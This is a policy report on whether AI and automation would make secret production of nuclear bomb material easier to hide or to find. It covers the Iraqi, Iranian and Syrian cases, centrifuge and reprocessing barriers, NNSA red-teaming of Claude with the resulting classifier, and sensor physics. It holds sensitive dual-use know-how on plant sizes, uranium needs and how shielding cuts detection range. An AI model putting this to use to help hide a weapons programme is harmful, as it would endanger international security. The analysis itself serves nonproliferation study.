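# Whether AI would make secret production of nuclear bomb material easier to hide or easier to find

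## How secret production of bomb material has been found so far

A nuclear explosive needs fissile material, which means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Neither occurs naturally in usable form, so a state that wants a bomb usually has to make its own, which takes tonnes of uranium, specialised plants and hundreds of people. Several states have tried covert production, meaning enrichment or reprocessing hidden from inspectors and other governments. Artificial intelligence and automated industry could make a secret plant cheaper and faster to build, but they could also improve the sensors, satellite images and trade records that outsiders use to look for one. Analysts disagree about which effect will be larger. This report starts with past discoveries because they are the only evidence of how well secret production could be hidden or found before these tools existed.

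### The material and why monitors watch it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites around the world, counts fissile material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly enough for one bomb: 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium.

Uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, makes up only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Enrichment raises that share, to around 90 percent for weapons. The usual machine is the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that pushes the heavier isotope, uranium-238, toward the wall and leaves the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge achieves very little, so plants link thousands of them. The US National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) estimated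 that a plant making ten significant quantities a year would need about 10,000 centrifuges, but would cover only about 10,000 square metres and draw about 300 kilowatts, much like many large commercial buildings.

Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons. Reprocessing separates it chemically from the spent fuel, which is so radioactive that operators must work behind heavy shielding. A state might bury a reprocessing plant, but it would still need a reactor to supply the spent fuel. A reactor big enough to produce ten significant quantities of plutonium a year would give off about 250 megawatts of heat, which the National Research Council compared to the output of a small city. Infrared sensors on satellites can detect that heat.

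Building a weapon is much harder to detect than making the material for it. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point out that weapons can be built in small laboratories or scattered buildings, whereas enrichment and reprocessing give off detectable emissions or need large plants. Stored material is even harder to find. The National Research Council estimates that a building the size of a house could hold enough material for hundreds of weapons, and that the radiation from it could be detected from about 100 metres away at most, even without shielding. Outsiders therefore have their best chance of finding the material before a state has finished making it and moved it to a hidden site.

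### Checking declared sites and finding undeclared ones

States that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, which are the inspections, measurements and records the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports figures the agency presented in Vienna that November. In 2025 its staff carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field across 191 states, collected nearly 1,000 samples, operated almost 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and acquired over 2,800 commercial satellite images.

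Most of this effort starts from a list that the inspected state drew up itself. At a declared plant, inspectors check that the amount of uranium that came out matches the amount that went in, within measurement error. For an undeclared plant, they have no records to check and first have to find out that it exists.

The Additional Protocol is a voluntary supplementary agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access to more places, including the right to visit suspect locations at short notice. In its summary for 2024, the IAEA reported that only 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements also had an Additional Protocol in force. It concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of those 137 states. For another 61, it could draw that conclusion only about declared material, because it had not finished evaluating whether anything undeclared existed.

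Governments also search for secret production themselves. The National Research Council treated national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, signals intelligence and other remote collection, as the main way to uncover it. The council also rated human sources highly. Even an experienced state would need several hundred people for a secret programme, and one defector can be enough to expose it. The IAEA has no spies, so its inspectors get such leads only if a government decides to share them.

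### Iraq, up to 1991

Iraq had belonged to the treaty since 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. Thorne (1992), a member of the agency's post-war inspection team, recalled in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the areas they were there to see covered little more than a quarter of the site. Iraqi physicists were working elsewhere at Tuwaitha from 1982 to develop electromagnetic separation, a 1940s method that sorts uranium isotopes with large magnets. Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors, estimated in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the whole effort involved about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost 5 to 10 billion dollars. They defended the agency on one point, noting that its safeguards covered declared material and that no treaty member had ever asked it for a special inspection in Iraq.

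Iraq's programme was exposed only after the country's defeat in early 1991. The UN Security Council then gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere. In May the first team visited Tarmiya, where Iraq claimed to make transformers, and noticed that the electrical supply was far too large for that purpose. During the team's visit to Iraq, an engineer fled the country and described a huge electromagnetic project. Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs just after the inspectors had left. On 28 June a team arrived without warning at a military compound, where guards refused to let them in. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about a hundred trucks leaving by the back. Their colleagues drove round and photographed the trucks. Iraq admitted to its enrichment work on 7 July. According to Thorne, its declaration included nearly 400 tonnes of natural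 uranium that it had never reported.

Inspectors, imagery and an informant all contributed to the discovery, but it came nine years after the work began and only once Iraq could no longer refuse inspections. Experts had misread earlier clues because most of them were looking for centrifuges. The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* recounts that American analysts had discounted electromagnetic separation as slow and inefficient. Davis and Kay called this a major intelligence error, which the IAEA and independent specialists had shared. Davis and Kay judged Iraq to be 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb, though only 8 of 70 planned machines were running at Tarmiya and nobody knows whether the Iraqis would have got the rest to work. It is hard to see what would have exposed the plant in that time if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait.

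### Iran, 2002

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, told a press conference in Washington about two secret nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak. Worldwide attention to Iran's programme began that day, according to Gerami and Goldschmidt (2012), and many accounts credit the group with the discovery.

The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks the exiles deserve little of the credit. *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006) draws on reporting by the trade journalist Mark Hibbs, whose sources said that American analysts had been studying both sites for about a year. The analysts had reconnaissance images and information about Iran's purchases, and they had given the IAEA the coordinates by the middle of 2002. The exiles wrongly described Natanz as a fuel production site. Lewis also cites a published claim that American intelligence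 had recruited a member of the A.Q. Khan network, the smuggling ring that sold centrifuge technology. He concedes that the full story must wait for declassification. If he is right, the photographs of Natanz confirmed a suspicion that other sources had already raised.

The IAEA's director general asked Iran about the site in September 2002 and expected to visit in October, but did not get there until February 2003. By then, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), Iran had installed over 100 of some 1,000 planned centrifuges in a pilot plant and was building a second plant for more than 50,000. Iran's reporting rules at the time required design information only 180 days before nuclear material entered a new facility, so a state under those rules could build most of an enrichment plant without telling the agency and break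 no rule. Iran's clear violation was its failure to report about 1.8 tonnes of uranium compounds it had imported in 1991. The supplier confirmed the sale only after repeated enquiries.

Inspectors found the next evidence themselves, in samples taken in August 2003 at a Tehran workshop where Iran said it had made centrifuge parts but never used nuclear material. The samples contained particles of enriched uranium that matched nothing Iran had declared. Iran said the particles came from contaminated imported components. According to the IAEA's November 2003 report on Iran, the country acknowledged in October that it had tested centrifuges with uranium at the workshop and had separated a small amount of plutonium between 1988 and 1992. PBS (2003) quoted the agency's finding that centrifuge development had gone on for 18 years and laser enrichment for 12.

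Iran's secret work went undetected for eighteen years. But the large plant was still under construction when the world learned of it, and Iran had not yet made highly enriched uranium in any quantity. Much of the disagreement about how well detection works comes from people who stress either the long delay or Iran's limited progress, but not both.

### Syria, 2007 and 2026

Syria came close to hiding a reactor, even though the National Research Council had called concealment of plutonium production "practically impossible", partly because of the heat. American officials said they began collecting information in 2001 on nuclear dealings between Syria and North Korea, which had probably started as early as 1997. They did not conclude that a building in Syria's eastern desert was a reactor until the spring of 2007, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian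 Nuclear Ties*. Officials told reporters that the conclusion was confirmed by dozens of ground-level photographs of construction inside and outside the building, according to the website of the television station 6abc. Israeli aircraft destroyed the site, known as al-Kibar, on 6 September 2007.

The IAEA's director general told Murphy (2026) and other reporters that the reactor was nearly complete and of a type that could quickly produce material for weapons. It had never run, so it had not given off the heat that can reveal a working reactor. Looking for heat cannot find a reactor under construction, which is when a government has the most time to act. Overhead imagery had not revealed the building's purpose either. Satellites could photograph its concrete walls, which resembled the North Korean design, only after the bombing tore the building open.

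The rest of the programme stayed hidden much longer. Syria denied everything, obstructed the IAEA's investigation and cleared the site, and in 2011 the agency's board found it in breach of its obligations (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). After President Bashar al-Assad fell in late 2024, the new authorities promised to cooperate. In a letter of 17 July 2026 they told the agency about another site, where inspectors found reactor fuel rods made of natural uranium metal (Associated Press, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). Syria had around 73 tonnes of the metal, 55 of them in rods, and had made the fuel in a domestic plant it never declared (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). The board closed the case on 9 September, after almost two decades (Liechtenstein,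 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria's past secret nuclear activities*).

The National Research Council estimated that producing one significant quantity of plutonium takes about 8 tonnes of natural uranium. At that rate, the Syrian stock could have fuelled a reactor to make enough plutonium for about nine bombs. Inspectors could not reach the stock for almost 19 years after the bombing, although the IAEA was already investigating Syria, and it was revealed because the government changed. Stored uranium gives off far fewer detectable signs than a running plant. But the fuel factory had been a working plant, and the IAEA could confirm it only with Syria's permission.

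### What the record can and cannot support

In 2005 a National Research Council committee reviewed US efforts to detect nuclear weapons programmes, from the Soviet Union's to Libya's. It found that "in every known case" US intelligence had learned of the programme relatively early and well before there was a bomb. Analysts often got the details wrong. They identified China's enrichment plant at Lanzhou two years before the country's first test in 1964, for example, but thought the plant was three years from operating. India's 1974 test came as a surprise, although Washington knew about the facilities behind it. The committee still judged that a clandestine programme "very likely would not escape early detection", assuming that states declared their facilities and inspectors could visit suspect ones.

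The list includes only known programmes, so any detection rate worked out from it is too high by an unknown amount. If ten programmes came to light and three others never did, the list would still show ten successes out of ten. The 2005 review, for example, does not include Syria, whose reactor American intelligence did not identify until two years later.

We can only guess how many secret efforts have never been found. A test, a threat or a defector would probably have revealed a large secret arsenal by now, but small efforts can be easier to hide. Iran's plutonium experiments went unnoticed for more than a decade, and Iraq separated a few grams of plutonium while inspectors were visiting its Tuwaitha nuclear site. The record supports fair confidence that big plants that take years to build would be found, but much less confidence about anything smaller or quicker.

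Discovering secret production after the state has its material does little to prevent a bomb, so a discovery should count as a success only if it comes early enough for production to be stopped. By this measure Iran in 2002 was a success despite the 18 years, and al-Kibar was a narrow one. The time available also depends on what a state already has. Before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. As of September 2026 inspectors had not been back to the bombed sites, Murphy reported, and it was unclear how much of the stock remained. When a secret plant starts from such material, most of the enrichment work is already done, so there is less time to find it.

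There are three views of how AI will affect this balance. The first is that it will make hiding easier, because general-purpose AI and automated manufacturing will replace scarce experts and shrink plants faster than slow-moving agencies can improve their detection, a danger Allison and Herzog stress. The second is that it will make finding easier, because machines can search far more images, trade records and sensor readings than human analysts can, and a secret plant has to leave some trace in them. The third is that little will change, because states struggle to absorb new technology into their nuclear programmes, as the political scientist Montgomery has argued, and inspectors will still need a government's permission to enter a site.

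## What AI and automation could change in enrichment and reprocessing

AI can make secret production easier only by helping with steps that are now difficult. To produce fissile material in secret, a state has to learn how the process works, make or buy the parts, build the plant, run it and supply it with uranium. AI models already give technical advice that could help with all of these tasks. Automation that could make the parts and run the plant with hardly any staff is still a projection.

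### A barrier that fell decades ago

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former adviser to the US State Department, studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, drawing in part on once-secret American and British government studies. He concluded that nearly all states could make a basic gas centrifuge without foreign help or restricted imports. In an interview about the study, MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said the technical barrier had slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary engineering tools moved far ahead of what centrifuges require while the machines stayed much the same. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with very modest technical and human resources, which he thought many or most developing countries could now match.

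A blog post, *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), quotes Kemp on how much smaller enrichment plants can now be. The wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee employed 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres under one roof and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant to make enough material for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria and run off a single diesel generator. Kemp thought such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

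Kemp's figures roughly fit the National Research Council's estimate for a plant ten times as productive. Scaled down to a tenth, that plant would have about 1,000 centrifuges, cover 1,000 square metres and draw 30 kilowatts. The two sources differ more on staff, since the council expected a secret programme to need several hundred people. Part of the gap is probably because Kemp's figure covers the people who build one small plant, while a whole programme also needs people to obtain and prepare uranium, guard its secrets and design a weapon.

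If Kemp is right, most states already have the capability within reach, so AI cannot do much to spread it. It could still help them build a plant sooner and with fewer people, and it could bring in a few states that now lack the money or engineers. More states with the capability would not necessarily mean more bombs. According to an early American report summarised by the Wilson Center, centrifuges could put weapons within reach of as many as 20 to 30 foreign countries, but only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Kemp told MIT News that most countries with the capability have been content to keep it as an option, so he wants governments to work on the motives for building a bomb.

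If a state has already decided to build a plant in secret, each month that AI or automation saves leaves other governments one month less to find the plant and stop it.

Kemp's conclusion also applies only to basic centrifuges. He accepts that export controls still limit the spread of better centrifuges and of other ways to make fissile material. A state with better centrifuges needs fewer of them and can hide them in a smaller building. If AI helped engineers improve a basic design, it could make those controls less effective.

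### Why some states failed anyway

One objection to Kemp's argument is that several governments tried for years and failed. He responds that they lacked the ability to run a research and development programme rather than the technology. He told MIT News that internal politics, bureaucracy and culture seem to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq, and that export controls can make the internal problems worse in states like these.

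Pakistan eventually succeeded, but its centrifuge design took six years to complete, according to an estimate by Kemp that Montgomery cites in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*. Countries that developed a simple machine of their own took two years on average. Pakistan worked from centrifuge plans that A.Q. Khan had stolen from Urenco, a European enrichment company. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and Urenco had already abandoned the design. They also left out the designers' reasons for choosing particular materials and dimensions. Pakistan dropped its work on a simpler machine to follow the stolen plans, and had to change the rest of its enrichment plans to fit them.

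Pakistan was copying a more complicated machine than the ones the two-year programmes built, which must account for some of the delay, so the comparison does not show that copying triples the time. Still, Khan's later customers had similar trouble. Iran recognised that the original centrifuge was poor but could not test its first machine of a new design until 2009. Khan said that the Iranians and Libyans "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". North Korea did better, choosing a superior design from Khan's range and moving quickly to make the parts at home, probably by 2009.

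Khan's customers lacked what social scientists call tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. How much AI would have helped them depends on whether a model only provides information, as blueprints do, or can also help solve problems, as an experienced colleague would. A good model can use test results to suggest why a part keeps cracking and which experiment to try next, so it could supply some of the reasoning that Khan's plans left out. Technicians would still need hands-on practice to assemble a delicate machine.

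AI also can't do much about a badly run state. Montgomery describes a Pakistani programme in which the uranium and plutonium teams competed and almost nobody supervised Khan. He suggests that Libya may have wanted its programme mainly as a bargaining chip. Better technical advice would not have fixed either problem, though it might have steered Iraq away from electromagnetic separation.

So the states best placed to use AI are those with working industry, determined leaders and a shortage of particular specialists. Many of them could probably have built a centrifuge anyway, and AI would mostly help them do it sooner. It is much less clear that AI would have made Libya's program succeed. A model that could plan the work, keep the records and catch mistakes would help with what Kemp calls hard, but only if the people in charge acted on its output.

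### What is known about AI advice

Little public information exists on how much today's AI models would help with enrichment. The main tester is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that looks after the US nuclear stockpile. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment, deliberately trying to draw out dangerous answers.

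NNSA then gave the company a list of warning signs in conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones, and announced the result in August 2025, as Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) noted. The developers tested it on more than 300 invented prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It caught 94.8 percent of the worrying ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. In real conversations, it flagged some people who were only discussing the news when events in the Middle East had drawn attention to nuclear weapons. A second tool that reviewed flagged conversations together had to clear them.

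The score of 94.8 percent measures how well Anthropic can recognise a dangerous question, not how useful the answer would have been. The red-teaming might have shown that, but Anthropic's account includes no results from it, and NNSA had to keep some of the information classified. NNSA took the risk seriously enough to spend a year on it, but outsiders do not know what it found.

Newer documents do not fill the gap. The contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) has a section on chemical and biological weapons tests but none on nuclear ones. Anthropic does cover nuclear and radiological threats in its published framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the industry's joint body is working on shared tests and safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*.

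The system card considers whether a model could automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development. Anthropic concluded that this one could not. It based that conclusion on its own AI research, where the model had not doubled the pace of work for a sustained period and was not close to replacing senior staff. That is only indirect evidence about centrifuge engineering, which involves different skills and a lot of workshop time.

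The same card reports measurements for biology, the nearest published equivalent. Anthropic asked specialists to work through harmful scenarios with the model and grade its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median grade was 2, which means the help saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Of the three chemists, two compared the model to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it a 0.

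In another exercise, five teams of biologists and AI specialists planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably distinguish the general biologists' plans from those of teams with a plant disease specialist, though the specialist teams scored slightly higher. Elsewhere in the tests, some of the model's numbers were off by a factor of ten, and it presented guesses as established figures. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught such errors more often, while others included them in their plans.

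If nuclear engineering is similar to biology in this respect, a model can replace some rare specialists as long as the rest of the team has sound general training. This fits the history of centrifuges, in which competent but unspecialised engineers often succeeded. However, the biology exercises ended with written plans, whereas an enrichment programme has to make the machines work. A mistake missed on paper can cause months of delay in the workshop, but workshop testing can also reveal mistakes that a reader would miss. The biology results could therefore overstate or understate how much a model would help an enrichment programme.

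### Making the parts

AI has moved closer to hardware work. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that the new model designed three working electronic devices from scratch during testing and made substantial progress on robotics evaluations. But a secret enrichment plant needs a thousand or more precise machines, and even if AI helped design them, people or automated equipment would still have to make them.

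Most of the debate about automated manufacturing has concerned 3D printing, or additive manufacturing, in which a machine builds a part layer by layer from a digital file. A state with a secret programme could print parts at home that it would otherwise have to buy abroad, and one printer can replace several specialised production lines. Montgomery cites Tristan Volpe, who takes the danger seriously and wrote in 2019 about how printing might lower the barriers to entry or speed up existing routes to a bomb. Grant Christopher's 2015 article called 3D printing a challenge to nuclear export controls.

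Montgomery doubts that 3D printing will matter much, because large components are hard to print, material builds up slowly, parts need manual work before and after printing, and it is uncertain how they behave compared with machined ones. The political scientist Amy Nelson pointed out in 2015 that export controls already cover some of the powders a printer would need. Montgomery cites Christopher's article for the point that printing demands a great deal of skill and machinery, so the two sides disagree mainly about how quickly those demands will fall.

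At a workshop in Berlin in April 2018, European and American specialists rated the proliferation risk from 3D printing as low at the time, according to the Stanley Center's *Additive Manufacturing and Nuclear Nonproliferation*. Earlier studies had found it feasible to print some centrifuge components, but could not establish whether the parts would perform well enough. Printing also cost too much to compete with ordinary manufacture at the scale most enrichment plants need. One participant said that developing a single new metal part could take years. The group expected factories that adopt printing to need fewer people in some traditional trades and more who can design for printers and operate them.

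The participants also saw some ways a secret programme could benefit. A digital design file captures part of a skilled worker's knowledge and can cross a border unnoticed. A firm that prints to order might make a restricted part without realising what it was.

The workshop is now eight years old, and some of its judgements about cost need revising. In June 2026 NNSA announced Aires Tide, a test vehicle that its laboratories developed with AI, supercomputers and 3D printing (NNSA, 2026). The agency said the project was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing. In May its scientists dropped the vehicle from 32,000 feet in two successful flight tests over Utah.

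It would be wrong to apply those ratios to a centrifuge plant. Aires Tide is a proof of concept, and participants in the 2018 workshop already thought that printing could compete on cost for prototypes, small production runs and complicated shapes. An enrichment plant needs large numbers of nearly identical machines, and conventional mass production is best suited to making those. NNSA also had three national laboratories, its own manufacturing site and two flagship supercomputers, which few states with a secret programme could match.

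The lower cost would not matter much either. Even if a state could cut Kemp's figure of 20 million dollars by a factor of 15, it would save less than 19 million, which hardly any government would notice. Saving time would matter more. Aires Tide suggests that AI and printing could shorten the cycle of designing, making, testing and revising parts, which takes up much of the time in developing a first working centrifuge.

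To make the thousand centrifuges that follow, a state might gain more from automating conventional machine tools and inspection than from printing. Allison and Herzog worry about this kind of general industrial automation, which could reduce the number of skilled workers and therefore the number of potential informants. But a secret factory would first need to buy or build the automated equipment, and investigators look for unusual purchases. No published case shows a state making centrifuges this way.

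### Building and running a plant

AI could save design time at the construction stage by producing layouts, checking drawings and scheduling the work. The savings may be small for a small centrifuge plant, since Kemp's version would fit inside an existing building. Plutonium production, by contrast, requires both a reactor and a heavily shielded reprocessing plant, and software does not reduce the amount of concrete either one needs. Construction robots might replace some of the workers who pour it, but this is a projection.

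There is better evidence for AI's usefulness once a plant is running, because ordinary industry already uses it. *AI and atoms* (He and Degtyarev, 2023) surveys three kinds of industrial use and considers which could carry over to making nuclear material. Anomaly detection learns what normal operation looks like and warns of a fault before a machine breaks down. Automated optimisation tries many combinations of settings or dimensions to improve output. Automated discovery looks for new methods or materials, as AI has done with protein structures. He and Degtyarev think discovery could eventually change nuclear production the most, but they found few applications ready for use.

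The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Appendix 1. Existing AI applications to nuclear material production critical equipment* covers about 70 items of equipment and processes in enrichment and reprocessing. It lists a nuclear use of AI for only six of them, and three of those six entries rest on studies from between 1999 and 2005. For nearly two-thirds of the items, it lists no AI use in any industry. Some of the matches from outside the nuclear industry are distant. The closest one for a gas centrifuge was software that adjusts the centrifuges in olive oil production.

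He and Degtyarev call the table a template, not a complete review. States also have strong reasons to keep such work secret, so an empty row does not prove that nobody has tried. But the table only weakly supports the claim in the article's headline that AI is "revolutionizing nuclear material". Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and its Convergence with Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards*, found gradual improvements, several of them only in simulation. For example, Chinese researchers reported in 2017 that an algorithm could reduce the number of centrifuges in a particular arrangement. Iranian and North Korean researchers have published work using similar algorithms to plan the fuel layout of power reactors, so at least some of the states that worry inspectors already know how to use these tools.

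Results from a civilian plant do not transfer easily to a secret one. He and Degtyarev stress that all the near-term uses depend on data from the machines in question. A state starting its first plant lacks the years of records that a commercial operator has, and by the time it has collected enough data to train a model, it may have most of the material it wants. A gain of two or three percent is also worth more to a company that runs thousands of centrifuges for decades than to a state that wants material for a few bombs and can tolerate waste and breakdowns.

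This reasoning does not apply to a state that already has a civilian enrichment industry. Such a state can openly collect data at a declared plant, train a model on it, and use the model at a hidden plant with the same machines. AI could therefore widen the lead of experienced states over beginners. He and Degtyarev propose extending export controls to sensitive production data and advanced computing equipment. They consider the algorithms essentially impossible to control because anyone can download them. Safeguards like Anthropic's classifier have the same limit, since they can only monitor conversations on the company's own service.

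Anomaly detection could also help a secret plant notice sabotage sooner. Foreign governments have tried to slow enrichment by sabotage, most famously with Stuxnet, a computer virus that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Industry already uses AI to detect cyberattacks (He and Degtyarev). If a secret plant did the same, its opponents might lose some of their ability to delay the programme without bombing it.

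Automation would also let a plant run with fewer operators. Kemp's small plant already needs only a few dozen technicians, so it would save very little in wages. Reprocessing might gain more, since its operators already have to work from behind shielding. Neither Kim nor He and Degtyarev measured any reduction in staff.

### Uranium, energy and time

Natural uranium is only 0.7 percent uranium-235, and AI cannot change that. One significant quantity contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which takes at least 3.6 tonnes of natural uranium to supply (25 kilograms divided by 0.007). In practice, some uranium-235 always stays in the waste. A plant that loses between a third and a half of the uranium-235 needs 5 to 7 tonnes of natural uranium. AI might help a state find ore or process it with fewer workers, but the state would still have to mine, import or divert tonnes of uranium.

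A plant can use less uranium if it extracts more of the uranium-235 from each tonne, but this takes more separation. Engineers measure the effort in separative work, which depends on how enriched the product is and how much uranium-235 remains in the waste. Software can find a sensible compromise between uranium use and separative work, but it cannot reduce both at once below what the physics requires.

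For a given product and a given level of waste, the running time follows from a simple relation:

time = separative work needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × work each one does per year)

A state can therefore finish sooner by running more centrifuges or better ones. Suppose a plant with 1,000 centrifuges needs a year to produce one significant quantity. If AI raised the output of each machine by 10 percent, the plant would need about 11 months. With 2,000 machines it would need six months, but the state would have to make twice as many parts and find twice the space. Automated manufacturing could thus shorten the running time more than improved operation could, but only by making the plant bigger. Starting with a stock of partly enriched uranium like Iran's would save far more time than a 10 percent improvement in the machines.

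Electricity hardly limits a small centrifuge plant. Heat limits plutonium production in a reactor much more, because splitting atoms to supply the neutrons also releases heat. A better control system can make the reactor more reliable, but the reactor still cannot make plutonium without releasing that heat.

As a rough example, suppose a state needs two years to develop a working centrifuge (Kemp's average for simple designs), two years to manufacture and install the machines (an assumption made only for illustration), and one year to produce the first significant quantity. The whole programme would then take five years.

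AI advice that halved the development time would reduce the total to four years. If automated manufacture also halved the second stage, the total would be three years. Raising each machine's output by 10 percent would save only one more month. The first saving is plausible with existing tools, at least for a state with competent engineers, though no public test has measured it. The second depends on factories that no state is known to have built for this purpose. Even with both savings, the plant would need several tonnes of uranium and most of a year to produce enough material for one bomb.

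## Physical traces and how far better sensing can reach

No matter how quickly a state builds a secret plant, it has to run the plant for weeks or months to make enough fissile material for a bomb. A running plant produces signatures, which are traces that an outsider could observe. Electric motors create magnetic fields, leaking uranium gas turns into dust, and spent fuel releases a radioactive gas when operators dissolve it.

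Whether an outsider detects a physical trace of secret production depends on how strong the source is, how quickly the trace weakens with distance and how much else nearby looks similar. AI can help analysts pick a faint signal out of noise, choose where to put sensors and work out where the wind carried a sample from. It cannot strengthen the source, and a state that wants to hide its production can often weaken it.

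Since the 1990s, inspectors have wiped surfaces at nuclear sites and sent the wipes to a laboratory to test for traces of nuclear material. These samples revealed enriched uranium particles in the Tehran workshop in 2003. But the method works only if inspectors already know about a building and can get inside it.

In wide-area environmental sampling, a team would collect air, water, soil or plants across a region and look for signs of undeclared nuclear work, without needing to know where a site is. The Additional Protocol has provided for this since 1997, but the IAEA does not do it and would first need approval from its Board of Governors, according to Glaser and Niemeyer's *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access* (2021). A large study for the agency in the late 1990s found that air sampling offered the best chance of detection per sample. It rated secret reprocessing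 as easier to detect than most other activities, and centrifuge plants as the hardest.

### The magnetic field of a centrifuge plant

A centrifuge plant gives off little heat. It also releases almost no uranium, because most of its pipes run below atmospheric pressure and a leak mainly draws air in. Habib (2007), in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, looked for a signal from the motors instead.

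Habib modelled 1,000 centrifuges of an older type, which could make enough highly enriched uranium for roughly one bomb a year. The plant would cover about 500 square metres and draw about 200 kilowatts. Alternating current in the motors creates a magnetic field, and Habib estimated that an instrument could detect it from 0.5 to 3 kilometres away if the plant had no shielding.

At these distances the field falls with the cube of distance. An observer who moves twice as far away gets one eighth of the signal. The greatest range at which the plant is detectable therefore follows a cube root:

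range = cube root of (source strength ÷ weakest detectable field)

If better software cuts the noise tenfold, analysts can recognise a field one tenth as strong. The range of a sensor then grows to about 2.15 times what it was (the cube root of 10), and the area it covers grows to about 4.6 times (the square of 2.15). Habib's results fit this rule, since the same plant is detectable from 1 kilometre at a noisy location and from 2.1 kilometres at one with a tenth of the noise.

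North Korea covers about 120,000 square kilometres. A sensor with a range of 1 kilometre covers 3.1 square kilometres, so covering the country would take at least 38,000 sensors. Cutting the noise tenfold would extend each sensor's range and reduce the number needed to about 8,200, still far more than anyone could install there without the government's help.

Moving sensors could cover more ground than fixed ones, but they would have less time to detect each plant. A drone that could detect a plant up to 1 kilometre away on either side would cover 2,000 square kilometres in a 1,000-kilometre flight, so 60 flights could cover all of North Korea. At 100 kilometres an hour, though, it would be within range of any one plant for little more than a minute. Its motors would also add to the noise, and it would have to fly in North Korean airspace.

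To extend the range from 2 kilometres to 20, analysts would have to cut the noise a thousandfold. If they did this by averaging repeated measurements, random noise would fall with the square root of the measuring time, so a one-minute measurement would have to last a million minutes, or nearly two years. Smarter filters could do better. Most of the natural noise at these frequencies comes from lightning, and Habib points out that its character changes little over long distances, so engineers can study it in advance and design a filter to match. Machine learning is well suited to designing such filters, but under the cube law even an eightfold cut in noise would only double the range.

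Real ranges may also be shorter than Habib's. He counted only natural noise, but many other motors would add to it if the plant were near a town or factory. He tested the model on a small computer fan, and the measured field fell almost exactly as predicted, but he measured it only out to 28 centimetres. His modelled plant draws nearly seven times as much power as the National Research Council's estimate implies for a plant of this size. If the lower figure is right and the field is weaker in proportion, the range roughly halves. Habib accepted that some of his assumptions might need correcting, but thought the cube law would keep the range short anyway. He also found that shielding could cut the range to a few hundred metres or less.

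The signal might still help somebody who already suspects a particular industrial estate and can get close to it. A positive reading there would be valuable, but a negative one would prove little because the plant might be shielded.

### Dust from uranium conversion

Centrifuges enrich uranium hexafluoride, a compound that turns to gas when warmed. A state with a secret enrichment plant needs a supply of this gas, and if inspectors are watching the declared supply, the state probably needs a secret conversion plant to make more. Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, suggested looking for the conversion plant instead of the centrifuges. Conversion plants handle the gas above atmospheric pressure, so it leaks outward.

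When the gas escapes, it reacts with moisture in the air and forms a very fine dust of uranyl fluoride. A detector has to recognise this compound, not just uranium, because wind-blown dust from ordinary rock also contains uranium. Natural uranium in the air is usually an oxide, whereas uranyl fluoride comes only from industry and probably does not last long enough in the atmosphere to build up a global background.

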